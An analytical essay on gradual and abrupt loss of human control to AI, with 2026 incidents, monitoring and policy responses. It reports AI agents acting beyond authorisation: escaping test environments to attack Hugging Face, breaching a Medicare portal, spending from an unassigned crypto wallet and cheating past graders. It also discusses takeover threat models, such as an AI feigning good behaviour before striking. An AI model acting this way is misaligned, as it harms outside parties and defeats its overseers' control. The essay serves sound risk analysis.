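Jedlička expects that resistance could also meet opposition from people whose jobs depend on AI companies, who could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" with plenty of money and political power, and that people attached to AI companions might also defend AI. He concedes that rulers who suppress an uprising may strengthen the existing order for decades. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but he warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging the odds only from the societies that survived. He accepts that people could still lose control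 permanently.

Jedlička gives good reasons to think that a smooth, worldwide decline is only one of many possible futures. This should lower the estimated probability of a gradual loss and raise the estimated chance of stopping one, but he does not say by how much. In the numerical comparison of the two AI cases, the gradual case became less harmful than the abrupt one only when the chance of correction rose from about 11% to more than 52%. A list of ways people might resist cannot show that the chance is that high.

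### Would some people stay in charge?

Other critics accept that most people would lose influence but deny that everyone would. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* agrees with the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger that the process is a problem but "not really an existential threat by itself".

Greenblatt assumes that developers learn to build AI systems that faithfully serve a particular person. Shareholders, company directors and heads of government want to keep their power, so they would ask their AI systems whether a planned arrangement would make them lose control, and avoid it if so. The result might be extreme inequality, but some humans would still decide what happened.

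Defenders of the original paper replied that powerful people already have less freedom than they seem to. Chief executives who act against their company's competitive interest tend to lose their jobs, so they may serve the institution as much as they direct it. The defenders also argued that people who insisted on making the decisions themselves would lose to those who did not. One defender gave the example of two groups competing for power. Both ask their AI systems to make them as strong as possible, but one adds the condition that its human members must stay in charge. The defender expects the group without the condition to win.

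Greenblatt doubted that the winner would take everything, and he thought that staying in charge might set a group back only once. This is their main disagreement, and it greatly affects the outcome. Suppose two groups start with equal resources. If one loses 10% of its resources once by keeping people in charge, and both then grow at the same rate, it will permanently hold about 47% of the total. If it instead falls 5% further behind its rival every year, its share is about 11% after forty years and 0.6% after a hundred. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. A continuing loss seems likely where speed decides who wins, as in trading or war. It seems less likely where people are willing to pay for a human decision, as in a trial.

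Advice from a loyal AI also helps less when the problem requires cooperation. If half of the relevant governments let their AI systems negotiate a treaty to slow a dangerous race, and the other half ignore their systems' advice, the race continues. One participant in the discussion argued that an AI that serves people's wishes will not give them advice they do not want, such as a warning that conflicts with their short-term interests.

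Even if Greenblatt is right, the loss could be final for nearly everyone. A few hundred people who controlled the AI systems would have the same means of suppressing strikes and revolts as an automated state, and they might need other people's labour just as little. Humanity as a whole would have kept its influence, which matters for whether the outcome counts as an existential catastrophe, but the people without influence would be no better able to correct course than if AI had taken control.

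### Whether a sudden strike is more likely

Some commenters on the essay about spirals thought that an AI system seeking power would avoid a slow takeover. One argued that the public already distrusts AI and would react once its power became visible, so a hostile system would do better to behave well and then strike suddenly. Another said that few people took airport security seriously before September 11, and that the government overreacted afterwards. This commenter therefore worried most about a threat that would destroy the world's defences all at once, before anyone had been hurt enough to respond.

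A third compared AI to European colonialism, which lasted several centuries but gained much of its power in quick campaigns, such as those of Hernán Cortés in Mexico and Francisco Pizarro in Peru, who had better weapons and many local allies. On this view, the overall process is slow, but the decisive losses within it are abrupt and violent, and people would see them happen.

All three are arguments that an abrupt takeover is more probable, which fits the earlier finding that the ranking of the two cases depends mostly on which is more likely. The point about September 11 also suggests that dread is somewhat useful, since people do respond to sudden, visible harm, if not always wisely. But it depends on a gradual loss doing visible damage at some stage. Another commenter replied that losing power to AI can feel like gaining it. Someone who types one sentence and receives a finished film feels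 more capable, although the AI made nearly all the choices. A society of such people might never experience anything like an attack.

The gradual and abrupt routes can also combine. One of Kulveit's co-authors wrote in the discussion of their paper that he was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because he thought it made a takeover more likely. An AI system that already ran the power grid and wrote the security reports would face far fewer obstacles to a takeover. People who responded only once the takeover began would be too late to regain control.

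### Telling a real window from an illusory one

Companies' current tests are poorly suited to detecting a gradual loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and groups only the sudden kind with the risks that leading developers typically cover when they assess what a model can do. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Chin summarises it, lists "high velocity" and "difficult or impossible to reverse" as separate features of a serious risk. A regulator who used speed as a stand-in for irreversibility would overlook harms that are slow but hard to reverse.

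Kasirzadeh suggests that different bodies should monitor different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole system. Duvenaud's interview with Wiblin also mentions a proposed index of how much agency people are losing. Such an index would track how much capacity people still have, but not how much they would need to correct course. In the table above, people had 70% of their original capacity in year 20, which was enough, and 58% in year 28, which was not.

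People can learn something about both by making small corrections and recording how much disruption they cause. Suppose a city's benefits office switches off its AI system for one week every year. If the staff fall two days behind in the first year and still only two days behind in the tenth, the city can probably still stop using the system. If the delay grows from two days to three weeks, and then comes a year when nobody remembers the rules, the city is losing that ability, even if residents are still happy with the service.

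Such a drill tests whether a correction works, but not whether people with power would agree to one. To judge that, we can look at what happens to decisions that cost influential AI users money. The window for correction is real if legislatures sometimes pass limits that large companies oppose, and if those limits are still in force five years later. It is probably illusory if limits pass only where nobody loses by them, or if exemptions soon make them meaningless. Opinion polls, expert warnings and protest marches show that people have noticed a problem, but, as with the famine warnings, an effective response may not follow.

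The effort needed for each success matters too. If a strike by 10,000 workers wins a restriction on AI in one decade, and a similar restriction takes 100,000 strikers in the next, people are still winning but their influence is falling. A record of victories would not show this unless it included the effort each one took.

Neither kind of test is conclusive. A system that was hiding its aims might allow a one-week shutdown but resist a permanent one, so drills are better at revealing dependence on a system than deception by it. A small restriction may also succeed because it threatens nobody important. A failed drill is more informative than a successful one, and most useful early on, when the office can still rehire the people who know the rules.

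## AI incidents in 2025 and 2026: whether warnings have led to correction

No society holds regular drills of that kind, but several incidents in 2026 served as unplanned ones. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves on computers and the internet, got into other organisations' systems while OpenAI was training or testing them. The people responsible had to notice the problem, agree on a response and make it work. Four facts about each case help to show how well they did: when the first sign appeared, when outsiders learned of it, what people did, and whether they could undo the harm.

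### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had already tried and failed to break into another government agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) follows what happened next through almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

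OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It told Australia four weeks later, on 10 September, by emailing a public address for reporting security problems. Nobody at the agency that runs the portal looked at the message for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard on 19 September. He announced the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it happened. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have known about it for the first 83 of those days.

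The delay did little damage. The agent had reached aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). The government closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the information the agent took has since become public anyway. The harm was recoverable only because of what the agent happened to find. If the portal had held patients' records, the harm would have been irreversible and the response too late, since closing the portal in September would not have made anyone's diagnosis private again.

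On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-security and electronic intelligence agency, published a notice about the risks of such agents after a different OpenAI incident. The government did not know then that an OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare portal five weeks earlier.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident behind that notice was a larger attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website AI researchers use to share models and data. Two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, got out of their test environment during a test of their hacking ability. They attacked from 9 to 13 July and took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to a timeline in Fortune (2026).

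Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attacker reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. The company had detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. Most of this harm was recoverable too, because credentials can be replaced and servers rebuilt, but anyone who has a copy of a private dataset can keep it.

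The public learned of the attack on Hugging Face three days after it ended, compared with 97 days for the Medicare breach. The attack's intensity helped people to correct it, because thousands of hostile actions in a few days are easier to notice than a single quiet visit to a statistics portal. There was also some earlier warning, which nobody used. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports that Hugging Face later found that the agents had been loose on the internet for more than four days before the attack, and that one had been in its systems for about two and a half days.

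The best chance to prevent the attack probably came weeks before that. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI agents had been using a German-language coding wiki as a message board since mid-May and had made more than 15,000 edits to it. The Medicare breach came 20 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI could have learned from either incident that agents under test were acting on the live internet without permission, but it had not yet discovered either one. Even if it had, we can't know that it would have cut off the agents' access. In the disaster records, people usually had the warning but failed to agree on what to do. Here OpenAI failed at the earlier step of noticing the warning, though the evidence was in its own logs.

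### Nineteen published cases

After the attack, OpenAI set up a public page for cases in which its models acted against instructions or without authorisation. It published six reports on 16 September, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026), and the total reached 19 by mid-October. Most of these incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and spent money from it to finish a task.

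The table compares five of the incidents. The last column is a judgement based on what is known about each.

| Case | First sign | When outsiders learned | Could people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages on the German wiki | Mid-May | September, from outside researchers | Yes, editors can reverse the changes |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | 10 September | Mostly, because the data were not sensitive |
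| Hospital bed data | June | October | Mostly, if OpenAI deletes its copy |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | October | Yes, OpenAI can repay the owner |
| Hugging Face | Early July | Within days | Mostly, apart from any private data that leaked |

In the hospital case, the model questioned in its written reasoning whether its actions were ethical, but went ahead. A second AI model, which OpenAI used to grade the work, did not consistently flag the behaviour. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks earlier training may have rewarded agents for cheating that graders missed, which led them to cheat more. If he is right, each missed case makes another more likely, so waiting for clearer evidence adds to the risk.

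OpenAI says it has since strengthened its security controls, blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its grading, and extended its monitoring to all of that traffic. These corrections came within months, but they came after the attack on Hugging Face, and most of the published cases had happened before it.

### Measures in force and measures promised

Governments and companies have announced a great deal since the summer, but much of it had not happened by early December 2026, as the table shows.

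| Measure | Status | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's block on live internet access in training and evaluation | In force, by its own account | No, OpenAI can lift it |
| OpenAI's published incident reports | In force since September | No |
| Outside assessors working inside Anthropic and OpenAI | At work at Anthropic; OpenAI has signed agreements | Only by agreement with each company |
| White House Accord: internal safety teams and outside auditors | Promised by 31 December | No, the commitments are voluntary |
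| Australia's AI regulator and duty to report incidents | Promised, with a law planned for 2027 | Not yet |
| Three proposals in the US Congress | None is law | Not yet |

AI companies signed a set of commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord, on 29 September. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so auditors who start on time will at first have no agreed standard to audit against.

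All three proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to an analysis published by the newsletter Transformer on 4 December. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast their models improve, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

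Australia's plan responds most directly to an incident. The government accepted all the recommendations of its inquiry into the breach, and ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that companies would have to notify the government rapidly when their models misbehave. In the Medicare case, this requirement would address the 29 days between OpenAI's record of the breach and its email, but not the preceding 54 days, when OpenAI had apparently not noticed the breach. The plan also includes financial penalties, which the government has not yet specified.

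Outside assessors could help by finding problems that a company has missed or would rather not report. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR and three other organisations. Both companies keep the right to redact what the assessors publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but readers cannot check the conclusions without the evidence.

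### An incident persuades where a warning did not

Whether the promised laws pass depends partly on voters, and one study suggests the Hugging Face attack could change their minds. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women who turned a dial to show how they felt about messages on AI risk.

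In the first round, in late July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, in August, the researchers replaced these warnings with a simple account of what had happened at Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. The risks now seemed real to them, whereas in July they had seemed like conjecture.

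This fits the disaster records, where donors and governments acted after a visible crisis. But it is weak evidence about how much a single incident matters, because Engagious gives no participant numbers and changed other parts of the script between rounds. In August, for instance, it added an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants may have responded well to it.

Participants in the first round also supported all six proposed policies, including incident reports and a way to switch off AI in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives were readier to accept specific rules than "more regulation" in general. So people may not need to dread AI to agree on a correction. If this holds for voters at large, it would help in correcting slow harms, which seldom produce an event as alarming as the one in July.

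### GPT-4o and everyday reliance

None of these incidents resembles a gradual loss of influence. The nearest cases come from ordinary use, where no agent breaks any rule.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed from ChatGPT an older model, GPT-4o, that many people liked for its warm manner. Users protested, some as if they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. This is a small example of what Alfour's soft point of no return would involve, since the company could switch a system off but its users did not want it to.

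But users' attachment to GPT-4o did not last long enough to make the change irreversible. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, when by its own count only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Both times, OpenAI offered users another of its models, so the case is weak evidence about whether people could give up AI. It does show that a company may quickly abandon a decision when customers object, and that a second attempt can succeed after most of them have moved on.

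*Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses automated analysis to look for signs of reliance in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. It identifies exchanges with "disempowerment potential", in which a user risks forming a distorted view of reality, adopting value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their own values. In one example, a user asks Claude to write an emotional message to a partner and sends it word for word.

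Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but the rate varied widely by subject. Software development made up about 40% of use and carried minimal risk, while the rate in conversations about relationships and lifestyle was about 8%, including less severe cases. The problem grew more common over the period studied. Users rated the affected conversations more highly than others, so a company that trained its chatbot to maximise user approval might make the problem worse.

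The study mostly measures the potential for harm, and cases in which users seemed to have acted on the chatbot's influence were rarer. A transcript can't show what a user would have done without the chatbot, and plenty of people send their partners words suggested by friends. All the data come from one company's chatbot. The study is also about individuals, and someone could make every private decision independently and still have no influence over the state.

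In the first round of the Engagious tests, the argument that AI is making people "dumber" did not work well, because participants who used AI did not think it was happening to them. They did worry about children. If people see the effect only in others, asking them whether they are losing their independence will detect the problem late.

### How much time the present pace would leave

The forty years in the gradual story were an assumption, and AI is now improving faster than before. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

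Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. Other ways of analysing the test scores give between 1.1 and 2.9, and adding other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica also points out that tasks with clear answers may be a poor guide to messier work.

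The table illustrates what this could mean for warning time, using the invented example of the spiral, in which people lost the power to correct course after about 27 years. It shows when that would happen if AI progress sped up the whole process, and if it sped up only half because the other half depended on how quickly firms and governments changed their habits.

| Pace of AI progress, relative to the old pace | Years left if the whole process speeds up | Years left if half of it does |
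|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 27 |
| 1.4 | 20 | 24 |
| 1.9 | 14 | 21 |
| 2.9 | 9 | 18 |

Governments took 13 years to get from the first warning about CFCs to the Montreal Protocol. A response that slow would come well in time if people had 27 years, barely in time if they had 14, and too late if they had nine. The right-hand column is probably more accurate for most institutions. Trading firms and software companies might replace their staff twice as fast because the software improved twice as fast, but a hospital does not.

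Neither column allows for further acceleration, though METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, Mowshowitz (2026) says a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, less than a year away, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. If the extrapolation is right, the gradual scenario could become the abrupt one before any of the slower corrections had started. Even if the pace held steady at double its earlier rate, Anthropic's models would progress as much in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect as they previously did in three years.

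Anthropic published a report on its models' risks in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The review was published in November, sixteen weeks later. Five days after that, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress, basing this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed. An early warning threshold is useful only if people can tell when a model crosses it, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the public models' relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

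### What so few cases can show

These incidents show that AI agents have broken into outside systems without anyone asking them to, and that a leading developer has overlooked this for months. They cannot show how often such incidents happen, or what share of them people can undo. Even if all 19 cases on OpenAI's page had been fully recoverable and were a random sample of such incidents, as many as one incident in seven could still be irreversible at the usual 95% confidence level.

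Published incidents are not a random sample. According to Reuters, OpenAI knew about the German wiki for weeks and later explained that it had not published the case because it resembled others it had already shared. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that independent investigators have since traced OpenAI's agents to ten more websites. An earlier METR collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, includes 24 incidents from public sources, of which 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. This split probably reflects which companies publish more than whose agents misbehave, and a company with no published cases may not have looked for any.

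*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, documentation of the system and what it can access, and details of the tools an agent used, and make them available to investigators. An outsider could then establish when the first warning sign appeared without relying on the company's account.

Incident reporting would not help with a gradual loss of control, which may never produce an incident to investigate. OpenAI's reporting framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. If a benefits office's AI system did exactly what managers asked while staff forgot how to do the work themselves, the office would have nothing to report under those headings.
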